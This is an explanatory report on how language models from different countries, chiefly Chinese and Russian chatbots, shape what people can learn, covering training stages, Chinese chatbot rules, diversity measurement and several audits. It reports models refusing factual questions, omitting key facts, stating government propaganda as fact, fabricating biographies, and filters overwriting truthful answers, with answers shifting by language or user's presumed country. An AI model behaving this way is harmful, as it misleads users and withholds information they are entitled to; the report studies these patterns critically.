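# Do AI models from different countries widen or narrow what people can learn?

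## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Large language models are programs that learn to predict text by training on very large collections of it. Companies turn them into chatbots such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Alice, which people ask about everything from recipes to wars. The best-known models come from the United States and China, but developers in France, Russia, Ukraine, Singapore, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere have made their own, under different laws and with different ideas of what a good answer is. A national model ecosystem consists of the language models that one country develops under its laws and the products that run on them.

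Someone who can consult models from several of these ecosystems might learn more than someone who has only one. But they might also get several slanted accounts with no way to choose between them, or the same answer from every model. The technical term for the worry about sameness is epistemic homogenization, which means a narrowing of the claims, sources and viewpoints that people encounter and come to hold.

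### One question, several models

*How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026), published by Russia Matters, a Harvard-based blog on US-Russian relations, tested five chatbots from five countries. On 21 July 2026, the blog's staff opened free accounts with all five and asked each the same nine questions within two hours.

One question was which countries benefit from the war. Claude, from the American company Anthropic, named China and to a lesser extent India, which both buy cheap Russian energy, along with arms manufacturers in general. It added that some people think no country truly benefits. China's DeepSeek put the United States first, for its energy exports and arms sales, and then mentioned Turkey and North Korea. Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, listed the United States, the European Union and China, as well as Ukraine itself because of the aid it receives.

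If every item on those lists is correct, a reader of all three answers has more supported facts than a reader of any one. But the answers can also be seen as three rival, one-sided accounts, because each list leaves out the chatbot's home country: the United States for Claude, China for DeepSeek and Russia for Alice. (France's Mistral did list Russia.) Another of the nine questions produced near-identical answers. All five chatbots, including Alice, called the conflict a war when asked whether it was a war or a "special military operation", the Russian government's term.

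Alice also declined to say who started the war, who is responsible for its outbreak, and who is responsible for its continuation, replying that it was best to remain silent. This is a refusal, meaning an answer that declines the question or a block that removes the answer. But when the staff added "In English" to the question of who started the war, Alice answered "Russia". This might be a prompt-language effect, a change in a model's answer caused only by the language of the question, or the answer may simply have varied on a second try. Russia Matters published only one run per question, so nobody can tell which. The same caution applies to the countries missing from the three lists.

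### Where a model's views come from

A chatbot's answer forms in several stages, and a government can act on each by different means. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) briefly explains how the models work.

In pre-training, developers train a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model carries the slants and gaps of that text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the political stances in the training data of open-source models with the stances in the models' answers. They found a strong correlation, which was already present in most base models and persisted through later training. This doesn't prove that the data caused the stances, but it is what one would expect if they did. A state that controls newspapers and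 websites controls part of the training text, so it can influence pre-training without dealing with an AI company. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues present evidence that such control already affects models from other countries.

In post-training, the next stage, developers use example answers and human ratings to adjust the model so that it follows instructions and rules. Lin argues that post-training changes the same weights (numbers) that store what the model has learned, and that the base model was never neutral. Lin therefore rejects the common picture of post-training as a thin layer of politeness or censorship over a neutral core. A government can influence this stage by regulating the developer, as China does. The results are often harder to spot than a refusal. They include the official-line answer, which states a government's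 position as plain fact, and omission, where the model responds but leaves out key facts, which some studies call soft censorship.

Products can also have filters, separate programs that check questions and answers as they pass. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a model whose weights anyone can download. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite responses about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Yandex's Alice does something similar. In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Samokhodskyi (2026) describes asking Alice whether Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre and filming as the model's truthful response was replaced by a refusal. A government with power over the company running the service also has power over its filters.

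Such filters aren't included when someone downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere. Independent groups have also retrained or edited R1's weights. According to Lin, the altered models answer the suppressed questions and keep most of their other abilities. So how "the Chinese model" answers depends on which copy is used. With a closed model, outsiders can't easily tell whether the weights or the filters produced a given response.

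The last stage is retrieval. Many chatbots search the web and give the pages they find to the model, which uses them to write its answer. A government can influence this stage by publishing a great deal or by blocking what others publish. Publishing can work because chatbots use whatever pages exist when reliable ones on a topic are scarce, according to Riddle, an online journal on Russian affairs. It cites a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, in which 18% of responses from ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini showed traces of pro-Kremlin narratives or linked to pro-Kremlin sources. A link isn't an endorsement, so the share of misleading answers may well be lower. Retrieval can also override the influence of a model's national origin. In the Russia Matters exercise, the Ukrainian chatbot, Lapathoniia, answered the question about who benefits from the war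 by citing an article on Quora, a public question-and-answer site.

These stages can have opposite effects. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty* mentions a November 2025 experiment by Gazzetta, a media research lab, on labour organising in China. DeepSeek's chatbot had more information on the subject than Gemini or ChatGPT, but also suppressed it more aggressively. A model may therefore contain information that models from other countries lack, but its users may never see it.

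### Why governments want national models

*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) sorts the stated reasons into national security, economic value, language and culture, and a stronger voice in international rule-making. The cultural reason bears most directly on what people can learn. Models that learn mainly from English and Western text may serve other languages badly and spread what critics call an "AI monoculture". Singapore funded SEA-LION, a family of models for 11 Southeast Asian languages. Its developers complained of a "West Coast American bias" in existing models. Taiwan built its TAIDE model partly as a counterweight to Chinese chatbots, which Chinese law requires to follow "core socialist" values. Taiwan's national academy released a test version of its own model in 2023. When asked "What is National Day?", it answered 1 October, which is China's National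 Day (Chavez, 2024, *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*). Training data from China probably contributed to the mistake.

The other case for national models is control, and governments are sometimes open about it. In June 2025 Russia and Belarus launched a joint plan for AI built on "fundamental and traditional values". Just Security notes that they restrict the global internet on the same grounds. A scientist working on Iran's national AI platform said it would keep working even if the country were cut off from the global internet entirely. Culture and control can be hard to separate. A Thai state agency released a model to "understand Thai context and culture", but Thailand heavily censors criticism of the monarchy, and Just Security expects that censorship to carry over into Thai AI systems. That prediction is reasonable, but only tests of the systems' answers could confirm it.

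### Pluralism, and who actually gets it

Media law has dealt with a version of this problem for decades. *Media pluralism*, from the Institute for Information Law (IViR) in Amsterdam, distinguishes external pluralism, where several sources each present their own view, from internal pluralism, where one source presents several views. According to a Council of Europe study, European policy first treated pluralism as internal, a duty within public service broadcasting, and adopted further tools once the media market opened to private firms. In a 2022 case about a Moldovan broadcaster, the European Court of Human Rights declined to prefer either kind. As IViR summarises the case, the court held that the two belong together and that states may choose their own strategy.

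The Russia Matters answers include both kinds. Claude's answer about who is responsible for the war's continuation is an example of internal pluralism. It put the primary responsibility on Russia, then gave the view of analysts who also cite Western arms and Ukraine's refusal to cede land, and then gave the reply to that view. The five chatbots' answers, taken together, are an example of external pluralism. Internal pluralism is convenient because readers can find several views in one place, but one developer decides which views to include. It can also mislead when a chatbot presents a well-documented fact as one perspective among several, which Samokhodskyi criticizes as "bothsidesism". External pluralism doesn't depend on any single developer being fair, but most of its benefit disappears if people consult only one source.

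IViR's third dimension, diversity of exposure, is about precisely this. For language models it helps to keep three levels apart:

- What all the models together say. The range of claims at this level is pooled diversity. The range that one model gives on a topic, or one country's models, is within-source diversity.
- What one user sees, which depends on the chatbots that person can reach and bothers to open.
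- What that user comes to believe.

The world's models can be very diverse while each user gets only one view. If twenty countries each permitted a single chatbot that repeated its own government's position, there would be twenty accounts of every dispute, but each citizen would see only one. No real system matches this exactly, but parts of it exist. Foreign firms often struggle to release models in China. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *Russia's war in Ukraine*, reported for Euronews that sanctions and regulatory action since 2022 have left people in Russia with little choice of chatbot. Samokhodskyi points to Belarus, where Western companies' own restrictions leave the market to Yandex and DeepSeek. A new national model may therefore widen the range of accounts available worldwide but, if the government uses it to replace foreign models, narrow the range available at home.

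Seeing an account is also different from believing it. A reader may dismiss the foreign account, adopt it because it is more fluent, or stop trusting both accounts. Researchers need experiments on people to find out which happens, because counting the models' answers doesn't measure what readers believe.

### Counting claims

The first level, at least, can be put into numbers. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, borrowed a measure from ecology for their comparison of 27 language models. They broke the models' answers into single claims, grouped the claims that mean the same thing, and worked out each group's share of the total. The Hill-Shannon diversity of the collection is then

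D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claim i, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over all the distinct claims. The expression inside the brackets is the Shannon entropy, which is high when it's hard to guess which claim a random draw will produce. The exponential turns it back into a number of claims. If there are K claims and all are equally common, D is exactly K. If some are more common than others, D falls below K. So one can read D as an effective number, the number of equally common claims that would be just as diverse.

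Hill-Shannon diversity suits this purpose because the score doubles when two collections with the same distribution and no items in common are pooled. van Dam (2019) states this property, called the replication principle, in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*. Raw entropy is logarithmic, so a model with twice the entropy isn't twice as diverse. Counting distinct claims would be easier, but it would give a claim that appears once in a thousand answers the same weight as one that appears every time.

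If model A states claims a, b, c and d equally often, each has a share of 1/4 and A scores 4. If model B states a, b, e and f equally often, it also scores 4. Pooling the two models with equal weight gives a and b a share of 1/4 each, and c, d, e and f a share of 1/8 each. The entropy is 2 × ¼ × ln 4 + 4 × ⅛ × ln 8, which is about 1.733, and its exponential is about 5.66. The pool scores slightly below 6, its number of distinct claims, because a and b have larger shares than the others.

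Van Dam shows that a pooled score always equals the average diversity within the sources multiplied by the diversity between them. Here that gives 5.66 = 4 × 1.41, so the two models are equivalent to 1.41 models with no overlap. The second factor would be 1 if the models were identical and 2 if they shared nothing.

Suppose next that model B refuses the question. The pool then contains only 4 claims, the same claims A gives alone. There are still two models, which is a reason to be wary of using the number of models as a guide to what people can learn.

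Or suppose B answers, but e and f are false. The pool still scores 5.66. The supported claims are a, b, c and d, all of which A gave by itself, and their effective number drops to about 3.8 because a and b now appear twice as often as c and d. The reader has gained two falsehoods and has to work out which claims they are. The score also doesn't reflect contradiction. If e flatly denies c, the score stays the same, because Hill numbers treat any two distinct claims as entirely different, so rival one-sided accounts can get the same score as complementary facts.

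Finally, suppose both models answer truthfully but each user consults only one. Each user then sees 4 claims. The pooled score of 5.66 describes the models' combined answers, which only the researcher sees. It represents the answers people receive worldwide only if they use A and B equally. If 90% of people use A and the claims are weighted accordingly, the pooled score is about 4.7.

The pool may matter even when no single user sees it, because models' answers end up in the training data of later models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this idea on a small scale, using the same formula to count models instead of claims. They divided a fixed body of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, trained each copy on its portion, mixed the outputs, and retrained the copies on the mixture for ten rounds. A single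 model predicted real text best over the first few rounds but then deteriorated quickly, and four models had the best average over all ten. This is decent evidence that several differing models lose information more slowly than one. But the copies differed only because they were trained on random portions of the same dataset. National models differ in what their makers want them to say, and the experiment didn't test whether that kind of difference helps.

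Wright and colleagues warn that their measure of diversity should be read alongside factuality and relevance. For models from different countries, it should also be read alongside who can use each chatbot and who actually does. The pooled score can be high even when a population hears only a single false account.

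## Chinese models on questions about Chinese politics

People in China mostly have domestic chatbots to choose from. The government began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and that summer it issued rules on what chatbots may tell the Chinese public. The Chinese companies that make chatbots also give away models that people download worldwide, so the rules matter to readers abroad too.

### The 2023 rules and how officials enforce them

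The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires everyone who provides or uses such services to uphold "core socialist values". It prohibits content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. Companies have to guess whether, for example, a factual paragraph about a protest harms the nation's image.

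Article 17 applies to services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which describes almost any public chatbot. Providers of these services must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before release. The CAC counted 238 services that completed the filing in 2024. Providers must also use lawful training data, screen out illegal content and retrain models that produce it. Article 21 makes violators subject to penalties under other laws, including those on cybersecurity and data security.

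*Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a 2026 study by Pan and Xu in PNAS Nexus, describes Chinese chatbot censorship as delegated enforcement. Companies do the censoring, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) monitors them and can fine them or shut them down. Chinese social media already works this way. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment report that CAC teams audited chatbots for "high rates of appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. From April to July 2025, the CAC also ran a campaign against "the abuse of AI technology". According to the CAC's own public account, Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, and other companies, including the security firm 360, got better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. The CAC's pressure therefore affects both training data and filters. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's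 Impact on China's Chatbots* adds that developers also use post-training to bring answers into line with the official values.

It is less clear how far the rules apply to models released abroad. Pan and Xu write that all models from China need government approval before release, but the Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. On that reading, a company could release an uncensored version for foreigners only. ChinaTalk found that two early models, Alibaba's Qianwen and one from Baichuan, gave different answers on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, than on platforms for Chinese users. DeepSeek's answers favoured the Communist Party on both. Once a company has trained political answers into a model's weights, everyone who downloads the model gets those answers, whether or not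 the law requires it.

### Nine models and 145 questions

To measure how much more Chinese models censor than foreign ones, Pan and Xu wrote 145 questions in Chinese in June 2023, nearly all in the form "Please tell me about…". They took the topics from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site in 2015. The full list, which they published, includes the man who stood in front of tanks in 1989, mass detentions in Xinjiang, protests over lead poisoning, and a boycott of *Kung Fu Panda 2*. One would expect censorship on most of these topics, so the results don't show how the models handle Chinese politics in general.

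The four Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025. The other five, all American, were two versions of Meta's Llama 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Pan and Xu held 100 conversations with each model and asked every question once per conversation, in random order. They tested the models in both Chinese and English, except for Ernie Bot, which they tested only in Chinese and with fewer conversations.

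The study measured refusals, answer length and accuracy. An answer counted as a refusal if it was under 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I am unable", a rule that agreed with human and machine judgments more than 90% of the time. An answer counted as "completely inaccurate" if it failed to convey the key facts. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to say that she is a journalist who was arrested. The accuracy scoring agreed with human judges 83% of the time, so a difference of two or three points between models doesn't mean much.

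These results are for questions in Chinese. Some lengths are ranges because Pan and Xu ran several models at more than one temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is.

| Model | Refusals | Completely inaccurate | Average characters, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% | 337 |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% | 386–425 |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | 18% | 244–251 |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 9% | 447 |
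| OpenAI's three models | 0 to under 3% | 6–10% | 382–998 |
| Llama 2, two versions | under 3% | no score | 318–328 |

The gap in refusals is large and hard to dispute, but answer length is much weaker evidence. Pan and Xu found that Chinese models still wrote shorter answers on average after refusals were excluded, but GPT-4o accounts for most of the difference because it writes far more than any other model. Without GPT-4o, the American models average about 390 characters and the Chinese models about 360.

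BaiChuan and ChatGLM gave inaccurate answers about as often as OpenAI's models, while Ernie Bot and DeepSeek did so clearly more often. Refusals evidently don't count as inaccurate answers, since BaiChuan refused most questions but had an inaccuracy rate of only 8%. If the refusal and inaccuracy rates are both shares of all answers, DeepSeek gave the key facts only about 42% of the time.

Pan and Xu found three patterns in the inaccurate answers. One is refutation, where the model disputes the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China indicated he was one, and that everyone should obey the law. Another is avoidance, which this reference calls omission. One answer about internet censorship described how the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" but didn't mention the Great Firewall, the system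 that blocks foreign websites. The third is fabrication. Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize while imprisoned for demanding an end to one-party rule, but one Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

The Liu Xiaobo answer might not be deliberate, though the result is the same for someone who has never heard of him. Pan and Xu note that models also give made-up answers when their training data contains little on a subject. If decades of censorship have removed a person from Chinese websites, a model trained on those websites may contain no information about him.

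Refusals also varied widely by topic. BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements such as the 1989 protests, followed by ethnic issues such as Xinjiang and Tibet, and then local protests. It rarely refused questions about leaders, policies or historical events. The pattern was similar for the other Chinese models. It resembles what researchers have found on Chinese social media, where censors are especially strict about collective action.

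### Do the rules explain the gap?

Chinese models might differ from American ones for reasons unrelated to the rules. Their training text might lack the facts, their customers might want different things, or their developers might have less money and computing power. Pan and Xu tested these explanations with two comparisons.

The first test compared answers in Chinese and English. If gaps in Chinese-language text caused the refusals, a model should refuse much more in Chinese than in English. Models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. I'd be cautious about using this test to rule out training data altogether, because models carry what they learn in one language into others. A model that learned mostly from censored Chinese text could lack the same facts in English.

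The second comparison used the 30 questions on the list that Pan and Xu judged less sensitive. These concern topics that people in China can discuss at least within limits, such as Xi Jinping, the Charity Law, the Great Famine and Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Pan and Xu also checked that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, had information on them. If weak technology or customers' tastes caused the refusals, Chinese models should refuse these questions about as often as the others. They refused them much less often, and their answers were about as long as those of the non-Chinese models, except for GPT-4o's, which were unusually long.

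That is good evidence against the technical and commercial explanations. It is weaker evidence against the training-data explanation, because a topic with plenty of results on Baidu probably also has plenty of Chinese training text. Still, missing data should lead to vague or invented answers, and it doesn't easily explain why a model apologises and stops.

Pan and Xu used a version of ChatGLM from before the Measures took effect, and it refused far less than later Chinese models. This is another hint that the Measures may have increased refusals, but it comes from a single model, whose origins in academic research might also explain its openness.

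Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that the rules cause the censorship. They observed a handful of models at particular moments and did not compare the same model with and without the rules. The CAC itself has described companies tightening their filters on its orders, so it would be surprising if the rules had no effect, but it is unknown how much of the gap the rules explain.

The figures may also understate what ordinary users experience. Pan and Xu sent their questions through an API, a direct connection for programmers, and consumer apps can add further controls. In manual tests, Ernie Bot sometimes told the user to change the subject and then erased the conversation.

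### From refusals to official-line answers

Most of those models are now three years old, and developers have replaced all of them. The American testing company Vals AI ran the broadest audit of the current generation. It put hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China to 25 models, ten of them Chinese, in five languages or scripts (Ozerov 2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*). It scored each answer from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China), with mixed answers at zero.

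DeepSeek's latest model still refuses many political questions. The other recent Chinese models rarely refuse, but they often endorse the government's official position. Some also criticise the government. When Vals AI asked GLM-5.3 Flash, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, whether China violates human rights, it answered yes and cited documentation by the United Nations, journalists and academic researchers. Chinese and foreign models overlap in the ranking, with Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro between Google's Gemini 4 Argon and France's Mistral Large 4.

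GLM's answer looks like a big change from the earlier GLM-4.7. When Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese-language media, tested GLM-4.7, the model tended to stop generating as soon as it reached something sensitive, such as a mention of activists. On Taiwan, it repeated the official line that the island has been part of China "since ancient times". But one frank answer is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. In *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) tested models that European companies offer, including a GLM model available through Mistral. By his count, 64% of GLM's answers in Chinese and 47% of its answers in English were propaganda or refusals. He asked about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Tibet and Taiwan, which are harder subjects than most, and he decided what counted as propaganda.

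The German company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark on 28 September 2026 that also separates refusals from official-line answers. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that the company put 967 hand-picked questions on topics such as Tiananmen, Taiwan and internet censorship to six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. It rated only 17 to 41% of their answers as balanced. In the rest, the models repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers 70% of the time, and Mistral Small 92%.

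Nobody has put Pan and Xu's 145 questions to all the new models, so the size of the shift away from refusals is uncertain. DeepSeek seems not to have shifted at all. The CAC's audits may explain why the others have. If inspectors look for "appropriate responses", an answer that states the official position should satisfy them at least as well as a refusal, and customers will like it better.

*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) warns that a seemingly balanced answer can contain state talking points that casual users won't recognise.

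### The same model under different conditions

A single score for a Chinese model hides how much its answers vary by language. Vals AI found that most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, but the differences were much larger in the Chinese models. Simplified characters, the standard in mainland China, also produced slightly more favourable answers than the traditional characters common in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

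Ozerov suspected that the models use the language to guess where the user is and what kind of answer is suitable there. To test this, Vals AI added an instruction that identified the user as a company in a particular country. Some models were more favourable to China when the instruction named mainland China than when it named the United States. This supports Ozerov's suspicion, but it doesn't show that language affects the answers only in this way.

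When Vals AI forced the models to answer yes or no, the results also changed, sometimes substantially, and the models more often reasoned about what answer was expected. Chinese models usually refused less often and endorsed fewer official positions when they ran inside software for coding agents. Finding out how a model will treat a particular group of readers therefore requires testing it in their language and in the product they use.

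### Who decides what counts as balanced

Vals AI explicitly defines an answer as having a "pro-China lean" if it agrees with official positions, describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or favours government authority on questions of value. Under the first criterion, a true statement can count as lean just because it matches an official position, such as the statement that extreme poverty in China has fallen sharply.

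A model's score also depends on how refusals are counted. Vals AI's chart lets readers count a refusal as neutral (0), count it as pro-China (+1), or leave it out. A model that refuses 60% of the questions and divides the rest evenly between critical and favourable answers would score 0 if refusals count as neutral and +0.6 if they count as pro-China. For a model like DeepSeek's, this choice could affect the score more than the model's answers do.

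"Balanced" has a different problem, the "bothsidesism" that Samokhodskyi criticises. A good answer about whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989 doesn't give two sides equal weight. The 22-point gap Aleph Alpha found between Claude and Mistral also shows that the score depends on more than whether a model is Western or Chinese. The percentages alone don't show whether Claude's other answers were refusals, official positions or one-sided criticism.

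Some of the testers also have a commercial interest in the results. Aleph Alpha markets "sovereign" AI to governments and companies as an alternative to foreign models, though it published its method and sample answers for others to check, according to Jarvis AI. In October 2026, two companies that publish modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models released their own measurements of flaws in the originals. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no independent replication of either set of measurements as of 1 November.

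Chinese developers have long complained about Western tests. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) quotes the creators of C-Eval, a Chinese benchmark, who say that English-language tests favour knowledge about the regions that produce them. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and is critical of censorship, agrees that this is a problem, citing a 2024 study that found ChatGPT's models leaned towards the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. 任's *Westliche Kritik hält Chinas KI-Aufstieg nicht auf* (2026), published on a Chinese state portal, more bluntly dismisses Western criticism of Chinese AI as an attempt to protect Western companies' lead.

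The complaint is reasonable on questions of value, such as whether stability matters more than free speech, where a Western definition of lean probably does make Chinese models look more extreme. It is much weaker on questions of fact. Calling Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist is wrong under any definition of lean, and researchers can count refusals without one. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media. According to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low cost open source AI models*, the models answered wrongly or evaded the question 60% of the time in English and about 67% in Mandarin. The test could only catch errors in Beijing's favour, but those were still errors of fact.

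The scoring definition is also unlikely to explain the language results, because Vals AI applied the same definition to a model's English and Chinese answers and got different scores. Unless its scoring method treats the two languages differently, the model must be giving different accounts in English and Chinese.

### What readers abroad and in China get

Chinese models now reach many people outside China. 任 cites a spring 2026 Hugging Face report in which Chinese models account for 41% of all open-model downloads, more than American models. Many of those downloads are for coding and other work that doesn't involve Chinese politics.

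A foreign reader who does ask a Chinese model about Chinese politics can get a fluent account of the official position and Beijing's reasons for it. Someone trying to predict what China will do about Taiwan needs to understand how its government describes the dispute, and a model that argues the case at length may convey this better than a one-sentence summary from an American chatbot. But the benefit depends on the reader knowing whose position it is. "The Chinese government says that Taiwan has always been part of China" is a supported claim, but without the attribution it becomes an official-line answer that doesn't tell the reader anyone disagrees.

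The greater loss is information that Chinese models might be better able to provide than foreign ones. They are trained on huge amounts of Chinese text about local protests, labour disputes and court cases, but their answers on these subjects have been among their least informative, as DeepSeek's were in the Gazzetta experiment. A foreign reader who uses a Chinese model alongside an American one may therefore get a second opinion on China but few additional facts.

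Chinese models can also give users the government's position when they haven't asked about China. In one of Aleph Alpha's examples, Qwen 3.6 answered a question about censorship in the United States with a fairly balanced description, but ended by defending China's way of governing the internet. Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported in 2026 that DeepSeek leaves out key information about Estonian security and inserts Chinese propaganda. That finding prompted a wider test in CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Aleph Alpha found that most answers to general questions unrelated to China were balanced, so the problem is occasional. In one odd case, DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

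Readers in China are worse off. They usually ask in Simplified Chinese, through services for the mainland public. Models tend to favour the government most under these conditions, and the Measures apply in full. Foreign chatbots that could provide what these services omit are hard to access. Someone with the right skills could download a Chinese model, ask it in English and perhaps get an answer as frank as GLM-5.3 Flash's, but people rarely go to such trouble unless they already suspect that something is missing.

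The models also make some things easier to learn, because they explain laws, policies and much of Chinese history in plain language and answer follow-up questions, which a search engine doesn't do well. On political subjects, though, they give their fullest answers about things people could already find on Baidu. Pan and Xu argue that the harm falls mainly on people who know little about politics. A well-informed user who asks about Tiananmen is often testing the chatbot, whereas someone who asks out of curiosity may learn nothing or be told something false.

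Current news can matter more to a user than the events of 1989. In July 2025, hundreds of Chinese children had lead poisoning from food that contained industrial pigments. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes asking DeepSeek about it at the height of the scandal. The chatbot replied that the government's priority was to protect people's lives and health, and that the government was already investigating. When asked further about who was responsible, it gave only vaguer versions of the same reply.

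## Russian chatbots on the war in Ukraine

Russia's most popular chatbot, Alice, was already repeating the government's account of the war in Ukraine to people who asked in Russian before the country had a law on AI models. Russia passed that law only in July 2026, whereas China has had rules for chatbots since 2023. Yandex builds Alice into its browser, search engine and smart speakers. The other large Russian model is GigaChat, from the bank Sberbank.

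### Seven questions in three languages

Ihor Samokhodskyi's Policy Genome project published an audit of Alice and five foreign chatbots in January 2026. He wrote seven questions based on Kremlin narratives, such as whether Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre and whether it had secret American-funded bioweapon laboratories. He chose well-documented subjects so that an answer could be clearly right or wrong. Each chatbot answered in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Two evaluators independently scored the 126 answers, according to Respublica's *Yandex*, which reprints an article by EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's project against Russian disinformation.

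| Chatbot | Russian | Ukrainian | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6 of 7 official-line, no refusals | mostly refusals or official-line | 6 of 7 refusals |
| DeepSeek | 2 of 7 official-line, 1 misleading | accurate | accurate |
| ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok | no official-line answers | no official-line answers | no official-line answers |

Nilsson-Julien describes DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers a little less generously, as mostly fully or partially accurate.

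The four American chatbots each gave 21 answers, of which 18 to 20 (86% to 95%) were accurate. ChatGPT did best. Samokhodskyi also found "bothsidesism", or false balance, in one to four of each chatbot's answers (5% to 19%). Since every chatbot had at least 18 accurate answers, the one with four falsely balanced answers must have had at least one that was also accurate, so the false balance was sometimes a matter of tone. Grok, for example, wrote that who provoked the conflict "depends on one's perspective". But on Flight MH17, the airliner shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, it reported Russia's denials and then explained why investigators had rejected them.

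Bucha is the suburb of Kyiv where Russian troops killed civilians in 2022. When Samokhodskyi asked in Russian whether Ukraine had staged the massacre, Alice said yes. When he asked in English, Alice began correctly: "No, there is no convincing evidence that Ukraine organized mass killings in Bucha". Moments later a refusal replaced the text, leaving him without an answer. None of the four American chatbots endorsed a Kremlin narrative in any language, so none can have called the massacre staged. DeepSeek answered the question correctly in English and Ukrainian. Samokhodskyi's examples of its errors in Russian concern other subjects. It called Ukraine's 2014 Maidan revolution a "coup" and the invasion a "special military operation" for "denazification". A person who asked all six chatbots about Bucha in Russian would therefore have found that at least four of the other five did not support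 Alice's claim.

The video of the replaced answer is good evidence that a filter removed a true statement that the model could produce. Filtering doesn't explain the falsehoods in the Russian answers, which no filter replaced. Those could come from Russian training text, post-training, or pages that Yandex's own search engine supplies. Samokhodskyi's *I tested Russia's AI. It knows the truth* nevertheless says that Russia has deployed AI as a "cognitive weapon". Samokhodskyi's *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda* is more careful and says its aim is to evaluate bias, "not to prove intent or infer causality".

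The audit is also very small. Its 126 answers allow for only one run per question, so a repeat might have found one or three official-line answers from DeepSeek in Russian instead of two. Alice's change from no refusals in Russian to six in English is hard to explain by chance. Because every question was based on a Kremlin narrative, the test could only detect errors in Moscow's favour.

The Institute of Social Sciences at Russia's Presidential Academy has created a benchmark for "adherence to ideological sovereignty", and Respublica reports that Alice came first for alignment with national values. Samokhodskyi and the academy disagree about what a good answer is, but both place Alice close to the official line.

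### Refusals and omissions about 2,371 people

Seven famous disputes are weak evidence of how Russian models handle other topics. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) at Ghent University used a much simpler prompt, "Tell me about" followed by a name. They analysed 156,486 answers about 2,371 politicians, activists, diplomats, soldiers and political scientists. Of the 14 models tested, two were from Russia, three from China, one from Israel and eight from the United States and France. Each model answered in whichever of the six official UN languages it supports (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish).

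Only 3.3% of all answers were refusals, but they were unevenly spread. The table shows where each model refused most, whether it stood out for omissions, and its average answer length in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Model | Refused most | High omission rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT (Russia) | in Russian and Spanish; about people born in Russia | yes | 1,155 |
| GigaChat (Russia) | in Russian; about people born in Russia | no | 2,357 |
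| DeepSeek (China) | in Arabic; about people from China | no | 2,884 |
| Qwen (China) | in Arabic; about people from China | no | 2,805 |
| Wenxiaoyan (China) | seldom refused, even about people from China | yes | 1,052 |
| Claude (US) | in Chinese | yes | 1,011 |
| GPT-4o (US) | in Chinese | no | 1,687 |
| Mistral (France) | in Arabic | no | 2,379 |

Among Western models, a version of Google's Gemini with its default safety filters on refused most often, particularly when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries.

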